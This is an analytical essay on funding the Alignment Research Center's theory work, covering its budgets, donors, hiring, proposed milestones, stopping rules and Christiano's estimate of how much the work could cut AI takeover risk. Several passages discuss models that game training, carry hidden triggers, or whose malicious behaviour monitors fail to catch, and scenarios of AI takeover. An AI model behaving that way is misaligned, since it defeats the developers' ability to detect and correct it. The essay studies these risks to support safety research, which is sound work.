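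It is also doubtful that theory got Christiano these posts. The Department of Commerce and the OpenAI Foundation both mention that he founded ARC, but they also cite his work on RLHF at OpenAI, and the Foundation emphasises his time in government. Neither mentions a theorem. A young mathematician who has spent five years on cumulants would have no comparable record, however good the work was. A funder who wants people capable of filling such posts should therefore probably encourage a theory team's researchers to spend some time testing real models, even though this would slow the mathematics.

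## Paying for theory and finding enough researchers and compute

Theory teams spend most of their money on people. ARC spent $1.43 million in 2022, including $21,709 (about 1.5%) on information technology, according to Intellispect, a database of charities' tax filings. It gave about twelve times its IT spending to individuals, apparently mostly as contest prizes.

### What ARC costs

The 2021 and 2024 figures here come from Grantable, another such database, and the 2023 figures from Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center*.

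| Year | Income | Spending | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $0.48 million | $0.15 million | 1 in April |
| 2022 | $4.47 million | $1.43 million | 8 |
| 2023 | $10.04 million | $6.27 million | 28 |
| 2024 | $5.22 million | $9.05 million | At least 7 |

These totals overstate what ARC spent on theory, because its accounts also covered the evaluations team that became METR. ARC hired six people for evaluations in 2022. In 2023, when ARC's income was highest, the theory side hired two people and hosted five visiting researchers. About half of ARC's 2024 spending was a transfer of $4,553,935 to METR. The grants database Kindora lists this transfer as a "program spin-off".

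That leaves $4.5 million for everything else in 2024. The filing lists six technical staff, whose pay ranged from about $122,000 to $328,000 and averaged $204,000. Dividing $4.5 million by six gives $750,000 per person, which is probably too high, because their combined pay was only $1.2 million and some of the other spending may have been left over from the evaluations work. A rough guess is $400,000 per researcher, about twice the average pay, to allow for taxes, an office, visitors and operations staff. At that rate, ARC's five researchers would cost about $2 million a year. By comparison, METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*.

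A new team might cost more to start than ARC did. Paul Christiano took no salary in 2022 or 2023, though the 2022 filing lists him as working 60 hours a week.

ARC's early money came from a few donors, most of them connected to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $265,000 and then, in November 2022, $1.25 million. Cause IQ lists a $1.25 million grant from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, so this is probably the same money. It also lists $1.5 million from Effective Ventures and $1,846,000 from Founders Pledge, though the Founders Pledge grant was for the evaluations team, not theory.

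ARC also received $1.25 million in 2022 from the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), the Alignment Research Center said it would return the money because it morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC's accounts for that year show a liability of the same amount, which doesn't appear to be included in the $4.47 million income. By 2024 ARC had sent the grant, minus legal and administrative costs, to the bankruptcy estate.

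ARC called this decision particularly straightforward because it still had most of the money and other donors were happy to fill the gap. A team that had already spent the grant on salaries might have had to lay off researchers to repay it. At the end of 2024, ARC had $3.7 million in assets, equal to nearly two years of costs at $2 million a year.

### Donors who made their money from AI

Philanthropic grants give a theory team the most freedom. According to Open Philanthropy, the November 2022 grant to ARC was for general support over two years, so ARC could change its research direction without permission. Coefficient Giving can also give far larger sums. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has granted $36 million to Redwood Research. That amount would pay for ARC's five researchers for about 18 years.

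The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, works in yearly rounds in which a panel of evaluators estimates how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommends $34.33 million in grants. About $1.7 million of that, or 5%, went to six recipients that do mathematical work on alignment: Timaeus, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, the Eisenstat Research Program, and the research of John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor. ARC isn't on the announcement's list.

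A Survival and Flourishing Fund round takes six to eight months, and the evaluators change each time. Past recipients have to apply again, with no guarantee of success, according to the fund. It also makes small advance grants, usually within a month of approving them. This schedule is a poor fit for a theorist who may need three years to find out whether a conjecture is true, though it suits projects that can show results within a year.

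Evaluators also struggle to judge mathematics quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that as an evaluator he couldn't seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely on heuristics. In an hour, an evaluator can read METR's report on a well-known model but can't check a proof about cumulants. Reputation therefore probably counts for more, which helps ARC, because Christiano is well known, and hurts unknown theorists.

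More money is coming. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects many of the new donors to be people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Austin Chen, 2026) reports that Anthropic had gone public by late November. Oliver Habryka, the founder of Lightcone Commons, warns in Mowshowitz (2026) that philanthropic foundations rarely attract excellent evaluators. His platform lets donors share evaluators and expected to grant about $20 million in its first round.

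These donors are not fully independent of AI companies. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). Chen suspects that both he and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, have much of their wealth invested in AI. This doesn't give the companies any say over what ARC studies, but if their share prices collapsed, most of a theory team's possible donors could become poorer at the same time.

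Chen asks how likely the leading companies are to lose roughly 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on his draft reported that Claude estimated 10%, and said their own guess would be higher, if anything. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth far less in that world. That argument makes sense for a group testing next month's models but is less convincing for theorists, because a long slowdown would give them the time they need just as their donors ran short. A theory team therefore has more reason than most safety groups to build up a reserve.

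### Public grants and money from developers

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. It has since announced the first 60 awards and another £12 million, for a total of £27 million. The project's research agenda includes complexity theory, game theory and learning theory, so it is one of the few large funds that explicitly invite work like ARC's.

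If the first 60 recipients shared the whole £27 million, they would get an average of £450,000 each, or less if the institute kept some back for later rounds. £450,000 might pay for one ARC researcher for a year and a half. At a university, where salaries are lower, it could support a professor's small group for longer. The fund is therefore better suited to getting many academics to try alignment problems than to keeping one specialised team together.

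Public money makes a team less dependent on AI investors, but it comes with conditions. The institute chooses the topics. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, co-invented debate. He is unusually well placed to judge theoretical proposals, but a theorist who thinks debate won't work may reasonably wonder how their application would fare. The institute also relies on developers' cooperation to test their models, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

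Developers have shown less interest in paying for outside theory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients through its AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. One grant went to Apollo Research to build monitors that detect scheming from a model's visible behaviour. This work is useful, but it doesn't address the question ARC is asking.

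A developer could instead offer computing credits. These would help ARC's researchers, who already use AI models extensively, but a paid account normally gives access to a model's outputs and not its weights, so ARC couldn't run its estimators on a closed model however many credits it had. Access to weights, saved checkpoints and the engineers who understand the training run would be more useful. It would also do the most damage to ARC's independence, because the developer could withdraw it and no other donor could replace it.

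### Timaeus has a smaller cushion

Timaeus, another small non-profit, also studies how structure forms in networks during training. It uses singular learning theory, which connects what a network has learned to the shape of the loss around its current weights. If researchers can change the weights in many directions without making the loss much worse, the theory treats the network as simpler. Researchers can estimate how simple existing language models are in this sense, whereas ARC still has no general method for trained networks.

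The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $276,000 for Timaeus in 2025, including $70,000 it had already paid as an advance. The other $206,000 was a matching pledge, which Timaeus would receive only if other donors gave too. The fund's matching rates vary. To collect the full pledge, Timaeus would need to raise about $69,000 if the fund gave three dollars for every outside dollar, or $412,000 if it gave fifty cents.

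The fund hopes that matching will make recipients less dependent on a single donor. Matching also means that researchers spend time raising money. Even the full $276,000 is less than the estimated cost of one ARC researcher for a year, though Timaeus may have other donors.

Timaeus and ARC are in a similar position with developers, and neither is among the four groups in the first phase of OpenAI's embedded assessments. But Timaeus can do a lot without such an arrangement, because some research groups publish small language models with checkpoints saved during training. ARC could use the same checkpoints once it has a method to try on them. An extra $200,000 would probably make more difference to Timaeus than to ARC, whose last published assets were $3.7 million.

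### Mathematicians, and the time to train them

Very few people work on ARC's approach. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers and names four. The same project's overview, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), estimates more than 500 for iterative alignment, which improves models by adjusting their outputs. That is at least 50 times as many. The comparison is rough because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and counted developers' post-training teams in the larger figure.

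The low number could mean that nobody will pay for more theorists, or that suitable theorists are hard to find. ARC's history suggests the second explanation. Its income rose elevenfold between 2021 and 2024, although some of the money was for evaluations, but it listed only six technical staff in its 2024 filing and had five full-time researchers in September 2026. When ARC gave up its FTX grant in 2022, it said other supporters were ready to replace the money. It may have had trouble raising money since then, but its plan to grow rapidly in 2026 makes this less likely.

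Alignment theory requires an unusual combination of skills. MATS, a ten-week training programme in AI safety, looks for candidates for its theory track who can write proofs and tolerate not knowing which definition to use. Past candidates have come from mathematics, theoretical computer science, physics, philosophy and economics. Abram Demski, one of the mentors, says that a good fit for his own group depends roughly on "philosophical skill times mathematical skill", so someone moderately good at both would fit better than someone excellent at one and poor at the other.

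ARC takes MATS fellows at its Berkeley office and wants them to have a strong background in mathematics. Each fellow meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not uncommon. Fellows also spend about a quarter of their time working with other people or learning about other people's research. If ARC's five researchers each took two fellows and met each of them for three hours a week, the meetings alone would take 30 hours, which is most of one researcher's working week.

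Not every fellow will want to stay, and ARC won't want to hire all of them. At two hires a year, its 2023 rate, ARC would need two and a half years to grow from five researchers to ten, even if nobody left. ARC could hire faster by lowering its standards, but its experienced researchers would then spend more time checking proofs. Hiring established academics would be quicker, if ARC could persuade them to leave secure posts for a project that may fail.

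When Christiano returned to ARC, he first advertised for an automation lead and for a chief of staff to handle work such as hiring and fundraising. He planned to start hiring researchers within a few months. These choices suggest that ARC's senior people are short of time, a problem that money can ease. Because Christiano also has duties at OpenAI and CAISI, the chief of staff may be the most useful person ARC could hire this year.

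Compute isn't holding ARC back yet. The 432-parameter network that it can't fully explain would run on any laptop. ARC also has large networks to study, because Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their models. But Arb Research points out that these developers generally keep their training data private. ARC would need that data, or a record of the training run, to see how a model's structure formed. Lack of access to this information could become its main constraint as soon as it has a method that works on small trained networks.

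### What twice the money would buy

Doubling ARC's budget would add about $2 million a year, enough to pay for five more researchers, but ARC probably couldn't find and train five good ones within a year. Spreading some of the money among other groups would get more people working on the problem sooner.

While an idea is still at the *discussed* level, grants to academics look like the best use of money. A physicist or computer scientist could try extending ARC's estimators to another architecture without joining ARC, and a grant of $100,000 or $200,000 might be enough to buy out a year of teaching. ARC would still have to explain its work and read the results, so ten such grants at once would be too many. Funding a rival approach such as Timaeus's would take none of ARC's time and would also protect the funder if ARC's conjecture is false.

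Money is most useful for getting an idea *tested in research*. A good engineer could find out whether faster code is all that ARC's algorithm needs to beat sampling in actual running time. A separate team could also give ARC the test with triggers hidden in small models. Small models are cheap to train, so most of the cost would be salaries, perhaps $800,000 for two people for a year at ARC's rates. Paying this team directly would be better than paying it through ARC, since it might have to report that ARC's method doesn't work.

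To get an idea *used in production*, a donor would need a developer's permission, which money can't ordinarily buy. A grant could cover the salary of an ARC engineer who works at a developer, as Goodfire's researchers will at OpenAI, but a developer can easily afford another engineer. If it turns ARC down, it will probably be because it doesn't expect the method to work or doesn't want to interrupt an expensive training run, and a donation wouldn't change either. An extra $2 million would also be tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model with ARC's software running alongside it.

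More money would help least in getting ARC's method *required before training or release*. A donor could pay lawyers and policy staff to argue for a requirement, but regulators can't reasonably require a calculation that nobody knows how to do. For now, one person working for a few months would be enough to write a safety case that leaves a gap for ARC's estimate, and to ask a developer how accurate the estimate would have to be.

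## Setting milestones and stopping rules for an unlikely success

Funders of ARC's theory work should expect it to fail, since even Christiano gives it only about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals. The failure may also be hard to recognise, because a programme five years from success and one that can never succeed will both have aligned no frontier models. Funders therefore need to look for intermediate results that would be much less likely if the programme were going to fail.

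### What papers, citations and staff numbers measure

The number of papers a team publishes measures how much work it has finished and written up. ARC could publish a good theorem about random networks every year and never explain a trained one. Citations measure how useful other researchers find a work, but they may find it useful only as a statement of the problem. Researchers still cite the ELK report, although ELK is still unsolved. In early 2022 ARC received 197 proposals for solving it and awarded $274,000 in prizes, which shows that ARC could get people interested in the problem.

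Staff numbers mostly reflect what donors believe and who is willing to move to Berkeley. Almost all of the Alignment Research Center's growth in 2023 was outside its theory team.

In 2025 Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that its conceptual and theoretical progress was the fastest he had seen since he first interned there in 2022. He knows the work far better than a donor could, but he was comparing ARC with its own past, and a team can speed up without knowing how much work remains.

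All of these could look just as good even if finding explanations for trained networks could never be made practical. They can help a funder decide whether ARC is a competent research group, but a competent group can still be working on something impossible.

### Seven milestones

The milestones below follow the order in ARC's plan, and ARC's researchers have stated fairly precise conditions for the first four. The tests for the last three are suggestions that would let an outsider grade the plan.

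| Milestone | What counts as passing | Who could check | Passed by November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide random networks | Less squared error than sampling for the same number of operations | Anyone who can follow the proof or run the code | Yes, at a fixed depth |
| Deep random networks | The same at 32 layers and a width of 256, without sampling | AIcrowd, on fresh networks | No |
| Smallest trained networks | Match sampling on the 432-parameter network and on retrained copies | Any interpretability group | No, though ARC roughly managed it at 32 parameters |
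| Keeping pace with training | Finding the explanation costs at most a fixed multiple of training, at every size tried | A university laboratory | No |
| Real data | Estimate a model's average loss on text better than by running it on the same documents | A university laboratory | No |
| Behaviour that sampling misses | Detect hidden triggers that other methods miss with equal compute | A developer or the UK AI Security Institute | No |
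| A developer's training run | The developer records structure during a frontier run and acts on the estimate | The developer and an outside assessor | No |

ARC has passed the first milestone by its own standard, which counts operations rather than running time. A convenient pass mark for the second milestone is the score of about 6.5 × 10^-7 that an ordinary sampler got on the networks in the first phase of ARC's contest.

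Random recurrent networks would be a harder test. They use the same weights at every step, so interesting structure is far more likely to arise by chance than in an ordinary multilayer network. Neyman thinks solving this case might be major progress towards an algorithm for every architecture. A funder should give ARC more credit for solving it than for another result on wide, shallow networks.

### Grading an explanation of a trained network

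The third milestone is the most useful for the next year because the networks are tiny and the test is already public. ARC's *AlgoZoo* gives two ways to grade an explanation. The stricter one, surprise accounting, counts the facts about the weights that could have turned out differently and had to be checked, adding one bit for each yes-or-no check.

The smallest example is a ten-parameter model that identifies which of two numbers is smaller and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. To explain this error rate, the researchers checked the signs of all ten weights and whether four of them were larger than 1 in size, which took 14 bits. Four comparisons between coefficients took 4 more. Checking that two pairs of coefficients were equal to within about one part in 2,048 required 11 bits a pair, bringing the total to 40. ARC counts this as full understanding because training plausibly needed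 about as many bits of selection to find those weights.

Checking every case like this doesn't work for deeper networks, because the number of cases grows exponentially and the explanation soon contains more bits than the weights do.

The easier way to grade an explanation is to use it to estimate the network's accuracy, then compare the error with that of sampling. The 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time. Estimating that figure from 10,000 random inputs typically gives an error of about 0.2 percentage points, so a mechanistic method with the same compute has to do at least as well. Because one estimate could be right by luck, ARC suggests averaging the error over copies of the network with noise added to the weights or, better, over networks trained from different random seeds. It has released five such networks. ARC says passing this test would be a major research breakthrough.

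ARC's researchers can describe what 5 of the network's 16 hidden units do. One of them roughly keeps track of the largest number seen up to the step before last. The researchers used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they can't use what they know about the five units to produce a competitive estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Readers might well find the description of those units convincing anyway, which is a good reason to require the estimate.

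There is also good reason to have someone other than the people claiming a result check it. In a comment on Christiano's announcement that he was returning to ARC, a reader claimed to have passed the test with a private tool. The tool's answer, 0.953019, matched the reader's sampling estimate to the last digit, but sampling needs about 45 billion runs to be that precise. More likely, the tool sorted the errors from one sample into categories and added them back up, which would produce perfect agreement without predicting anything. Outsiders can't tell because the code isn't public.

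### From small networks to a developer's run

ARC's first serious attempt at the fourth milestone uses a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second layer of weights. The advice consists of tables of coefficients that describe the function the network computes just before its output. ARC believes a program could learn these tables during training. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from them, which ARC can do by brute force if the hidden layer is far larger than the input. In 2025, ARC had only partly worked out how to sum the series in other cases.

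A tester would have to measure the compute needed to explain networks of several sizes, because a small difference in growth rates matters a lot at frontier scale. If that compute grew as the 1.1 power of training compute, a training run a million times larger would raise the ratio of explanation compute to training compute about fourfold. With a power of 1.5, the ratio would rise a thousandfold.

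Chess could provide a test between these toy networks and a language model. Stockfish, a chess program, uses a fairly small network to judge positions. Christiano suggests that ARC first predict how often White would win from a given position if both players moved at random, and do so more accurately than by playing out games. ARC would then try to use the network's weights to explain why its judgments correlate with those win rates. He thinks the first step is probably very tractable and the second would be perhaps halfway to explaining a language model. The rules of chess are fully known, so ARC couldn't blame a failure on strange data.

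Christiano expects to be able to test his ideas about real data fairly quickly once ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings. The test in the table needs a model whose training documents are public and a much larger set of documents to supply the reference answer.

For the sixth milestone, the testers have to settle the details in advance. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* starts from a given distribution of inputs, a model, and a specification of what counts as a catastrophe. If ARC could adjust any of these after seeing the results, the test would be worthless. The testers should also include models with no trigger, since otherwise ARC could pass by always reporting one. If they flip a coin for each of 20 models to decide whether to plant a trigger, someone guessing at random would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. ARC's method would also have to beat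 importance sampling, which it failed to do on small language models in 2024.

The last milestone requires the developer to act on the estimate. If a company ran ARC's software alongside a frontier model but would have released the model regardless of the result, the idea would still be at the *tested in research* level.

Even a team that passed all seven would still have to define what the model should be aligned to.

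### How much a milestone should change the odds

Before the result is in, a funder can estimate two chances: that the team will pass the milestone if the programme will eventually succeed, and that it will pass if the programme will eventually fail. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 80% and 30%, and that the funder initially gives the programme a 10% chance of eventual success.

Out of 1,000 such programmes, 100 will succeed, and 80 of those will pass the milestone. The other 900 will fail, but 270 of them will pass it too. So 80 of the 350 programmes that pass will succeed, or about 23%. Of the 650 that miss the milestone, 20 will succeed, so a miss lowers the chance of success from 10% to about 3%.

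| Chance of passing if the programme will succeed | Chance of passing if it will fail | Chance of success after a pass | Chance of success after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 23% | 3% |
| 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 5% |
| 40% | 2% | 69% | 6% |

The second row is an easy milestone. Passing it raises the chance of success by only half a percentage point, because nearly every failing programme also passes. Missing it lowers the chance by more, but that happens less than 10% of the time. The third row is a hard milestone, so passing it would raise the chance of success a lot, while missing it would barely lower it.

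The chance that an ultimately unsuccessful programme would pass a milestone is hard to estimate. If it is 60% rather than 30%, passing the first milestone in the table raises the chance of success to 13% rather than 23%. ARC's staff are likely to put the chance of a false pass too low, because they think each step is meaningful. A sceptic who knows the work, such as David Matolcsi, might put it too high. The funder could ask both for their estimates before the test and check whether they lead to different decisions.

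Passing two independent milestones, each with the 80% and 30% chances, would raise a 10% prior to 44%. But if any method that passes the first is bound to pass the second, the second adds no evidence and the chance stays at 23%. A result on random networks 1,024 units wide would add little for nearly the same reason, since ARC already has a theorem about wide networks. An explanation of the 432-parameter network would be much stronger evidence.

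### What became of ARC's earlier goals

| Date | Goal or forecast | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that survives the worst-case method | None found, but the forecast had no deadline |
| 2021 | Solve ELK in the worst case | Unsolved |
| 2022 | A general estimator for heuristic arguments | Unsolved, and no longer ARC's main focus |
| 2025 | Publish an algorithm and proof for random networks within months | Published in May 2026, with a narrower proof |
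| 2025 | Publish the work on random products within months | Released as internal notes |
| 2025 | Estimate the output of a partly trained two-layer network | No finished result announced |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has been fairly reliable about results it already mostly had. In 2025 Neyman wrote that ARC believed it had an algorithm and a proof for random networks, and he gave ReLU as an example of the activation functions he meant. ARC's published proof doesn't cover ReLU. Neyman's post also described ARC's work on two-layer networks. On 12 November 2026, ARC's website listed nothing newer than Winer's overview, and none of the posts listed there announced that this work was complete.

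The long-range goals have gone worse, and these near-term successes are little evidence about them. The 2021 forecast is also impossible to score, because a strategy might still turn up. Comparing it directly with Christiano's current 10% would be misleading, because that figure is for a much more demanding prediction. It requires automatic explanations that both work on real data and beat sampling before AI makes ARC's researchers redundant. Matolcsi recalled that when he worked at ARC, people there usually gave its ambitious plans a 10–20% chance.

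A theory team should sometimes change its goals, for example after finding a counterexample to its conjecture. A change is easier to trust if the team explains what went wrong with the old goal and chooses a new one that it could clearly fail to reach. ARC's move to the matching sampling principle does well on both counts. eregis found that ELK made sense philosophically but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models. With the new principle, anyone can run an experiment to compare an estimator with sampling.

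In another respect, the new goal is less demanding. ARC's researchers now concentrate on matching sampling, which they generally consider easier than fully understanding a network. This is a reasonable first step, but it would be a problem if ARC declared success there, because the plan needs estimates far better than sampling provides for rare events.

Anomaly detection looks more like a case of changing the goal. It was one of the two main ways the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expected its explanations to solve ELK, but ARC's Winer now calls it optional. ARC may be right to leave it for later, but a funder should record the goal as unmet rather than withdrawn.

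Christiano's decision to explain everything in a purely computational system has made part of the plan harder. He acknowledges that ARC could no longer excuse a failure in that part by calling something a brute fact. Funders should welcome this revision because it leaves ARC fewer ways to explain away a bad result.

A funder can track changes in a team's goals by saving each goal in its original words, with the date, and adding new goals underneath. Without this list, the funder can easily judge the team only by the goals it still talks about.

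### Evidence from other risky research

Expert reviewers can predict research results to some extent. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 research grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health. After they adjusted for the applicant's record, a reviewer score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations.

That average hides a lot of disagreement about individual proposals. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the reviewers weren't choosing between excellent and terrible proposals. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues had 142 researchers each score 15 of 150 medical proposals, and the researchers gave lower scores to the most novel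 ideas. A donor who asks two mathematicians about ARC should therefore expect them to disagree, and shouldn't treat one bad review as decisive.

Patient funding seems to help. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2011) studied biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which supports people for years at a time and tolerates early failure. They produced 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%, than similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary grants, but they also produced more flops. Some of the difference may come from the institute's careful selection of scientists. Citations are also a better measure of success in biology than in a programme that succeeds only if it changes how developers train models.

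Milestones can do harm if people lose money by missing them. Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso (2013) had volunteers run a simulated lemonade stand, where the best strategy was hard to find and experimenting cost money at first. About 80% ended up in the best location when pay depended only on profits in the second half, compared with about 40% when it depended on profits throughout. The threat of early dismissal also discouraged experimenting, but a payment to those dismissed reduced this effect. A research programme is very different from a lemonade stand, but the incentive is similar. A theorist whose salary depends on passing a test in six months will try to choose an easy one, and the funder will learn very little from the result.

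Small early grants can help show whether something works. Sabrina Howell (2017) found that a first grant of $150,000 from the US Department of Energy raised a small firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, while a second grant of about $1 million had much less effect. Those firms were building prototypes, so the comparison with theory is loose. The closest parallel is paying a separate team to test ARC's estimator on small models, which would cost much less than funding ARC for years.

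### When ARC would give up

In August 2026 Christiano wrote that if ARC's bet fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6–12 months (between February and August 2027). This forecast doesn't commit ARC to stopping. He didn't put a number on "significant" or say what result would convince him that the bet had failed.

The forecast could still be informative. Suppose the programme has a 10% chance of success and that, if it is doomed, ARC has a 40% chance of discovering this by August 2027 and would announce it. If ARC makes no such announcement by then, the chance of success rises to about 16%. But if ARC would keep going whatever it found, a donor's estimate would stay at 10% without an announcement.

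Christiano's other condition is more precise. He says ARC is prepared to give up on a method that doesn't scale as well as training does. An outsider could measure this if ARC specified which networks to use and how large a fixed overhead it would allow. But the condition applies only to individual methods, so ARC could continue the programme indefinitely by replacing each failed method with another. Winer warns that continued failure to find good toy examples would be a huge red flag, but he sets no deadline and doesn't say what ARC would do about it.

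ARC's researchers seem sincere about wanting to know if they are wrong. Even so, none of these statements would oblige them to stop.

A donor could write a more definite rule into a grant. For example, by 31 August 2027 a university group would test ARC's method on the 432-parameter network and ten newly trained copies, allowing as much compute as 10,000 runs of each network. If the method's average squared error was no greater than sampling's, the donor would renew the grant for two years. Otherwise the donor would pay for one final year, giving ARC's researchers time to publish what they had learned and look for other work. The final year also means that nobody loses their salary by admitting early that the method doesn't work. The donor and ARC could replace the test if both agreed before seeing any results.

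With the illustrative numbers above, this rule would end one in five programmes that would have succeeded. A donor who finds that too high could stop only after two missed milestones. If the misses were independent, this would end only 4% of the programmes that would have succeeded, and a programme that missed both would have less than a 1% chance of success. But the donor would spend at least another year funding programmes that are going to fail.

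A decision to stop need not be permanent. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks language models are rapidly getting better at the kind of problem it works on. If ARC gave up in 2027, someone could still test each new generation of models on the 432-parameter network, for very little money, and restart the programme if one passed.

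## Deciding whether to make the bet now

Milestones help a funder decide when to stop funding ARC, but someone first has to decide whether ARC's work is a better use of money and people than the alternatives. Paul Christiano made the case for ARC's work when he returned there in August 2026, and he quantified most of his argument.

### Christiano's argument, step by step

Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before anyone builds broadly superhuman AI. He counts them as having broken down if developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over.

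He expects the methods to fail together if they fail at all. If three methods each had an independent 30% chance of failing, all three would fail less than 3% of the time. But if capable models turn to training-gaming however developers change training, every attempt to shape how models generalise fails at once. Monitoring fails when people with only untrusted AI advice can't recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out. Better detection would still reveal the problem without fixing it.

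Researchers would then have months or years to find a replacement, not decades. Christiano thinks that delaying uncontrollable AI by four years would be very hard even after dramatic evidence of danger. People would spend much of that time on emergencies. AI systems would help, but he worries that their conceptual research might still be "slop" that only looks good in the short term.

Researchers could instead wait and learn from how the methods fail. Christiano doubts they would learn much, because a model that hacks Hugging Face for reward and one that tries to take over the US government could be doing the same thing at different levels of ability. He also has some faith in thinking ahead because he thinks an essay he wrote in 2016 about the likely shape of transformative AI describes 2026 well, though that is his own assessment of a single essay.

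He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is practical. If these chances were 90% and 45%, there would be about a 40% chance that both are true. For the overall chance to be 10%, ARC would then need a one-in-four chance of finishing the method in time.

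Counting some smaller benefits as well, he thinks ARC's work over the next few years could cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, which is 0.4 percentage points, or 2% of the risk. If all of that reduction came from the 10% chance of success, success would have to cut the risk by 4 points, or a fifth, counting only what wouldn't have happened without ARC. For example, success might remove half the risk, and ARC's work might raise the chance of that success from 6% to 10%.

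| Chance that ARC succeeds | Fall in takeover risk | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points | 19.6% |
| 5% | 0.2 points | 19.8% |
| 1% | 0.04 points | 19.96% |
| 0.1% | 0.004 points | 19.996% |

At a 1% chance, even a success that removed the entire risk would be worth only 0.2 points.

All four inputs are judgements: the initial risk, the chance that existing methods break down, ARC's chance of success, and how much success would help. Christiano gives the least argument for the last. He says it shouldn't be obvious that ARC's success would solve the heart of the problem, but that, having thought about alignment for a very long time, he is confident it would.

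One way to check Christiano's 2% figure is to apply it to other safety teams. The roughly 500 people who work on iterative alignment would make 100 teams of ARC's size. If each team cut the remaining risk by 2%, the risk would fall from 20% to below 3%, which hardly anyone expects. Christiano must therefore think ARC is a much better bet than the average safety team, and he does say that very few other options compete with it.

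### How much of the risk comes too soon

In September 2026 Christiano put the risk of losing control of AI at 15% over the next three years. If the total risk is 20%, three-quarters of it falls in that period. RLHF took five years to get from a paper to customers. If ARC's method took more than three years, only 5 of the 20 percentage points of risk would remain, and success would have to remove 4 of them to be worth the 0.4 points. If the total risk were 30%, success would have to remove about a quarter of what remained.

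This calculation is rough because the two estimates come from different statements and describe slightly different events. It also treats the speed of AI progress as fixed. Most of the value of ARC's work comes from cases where progress is slow, because ARC then has more time to finish and more of the risk still lies ahead. A funder who expects superhuman AI in the 2030s should therefore value ARC more than one who expects it in 2028.

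Christiano is very uncertain about this, though he cites OpenAI's prediction that AI may be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. He writes that six months after that, there could have been more algorithmic progress than in the nearly ten years since the transformer. A theory that was two years from completion would then be too late unless AI had also sped up work on it.

### A former researcher's odds

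David Matolcsi, who left ARC because he doubted its plan could work, gives the ambitious version roughly a 0% chance. He admits this may sound overconfident, but writes that the stakes are so high that raising the number out of caution would oblige him to go back to work at ARC. He calls this Pascal-mugging himself, after a thought experiment in which a mugger persuades someone to hand over their wallet by promising an enormous reward that he will almost certainly never deliver.

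This explanation is honest, but it doesn't help a funder choose between 1% and 0.01%. Averaging doesn't help much either. An equal-weight average of Christiano's 10% and Matolcsi's 0% is 5%, and no sceptic's estimate could lower the optimist's figure by more than half this way. Both men's views are also subject to a selection effect, since people who believe in the plan stay at ARC and people who don't tend to leave.

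The Alignment Research Center (ARC) recommends Matolcsi's posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its research, but notes that they don't cover much of what it now considers central. Christiano replied to the posts in 2026 that ARC's answers had become bolder and easier to falsify, so ARC should succeed or fail faster. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond properly. His 0% estimate therefore applies to the plan as it stood when he left.

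He did say that a single method that explains several small networks trained on different tasks would give him hope. He also saw a decent chance that ARC's work would produce some useful experimental technique along the way. The table leaves out that possibility, which may be the best argument for funding ARC that a sceptic could accept.

### Whether existing methods are methods at all

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, objected to the first number in Christiano's argument. Christiano says today's AI systems aren't aligned with what people intend, so Habryka couldn't see how the methods that produced them could have a 70–80% chance of scaling to superhuman AI. Christiano replied that he was asking only whether the methods could prevent a takeover, and that developers could push them much harder than they do.

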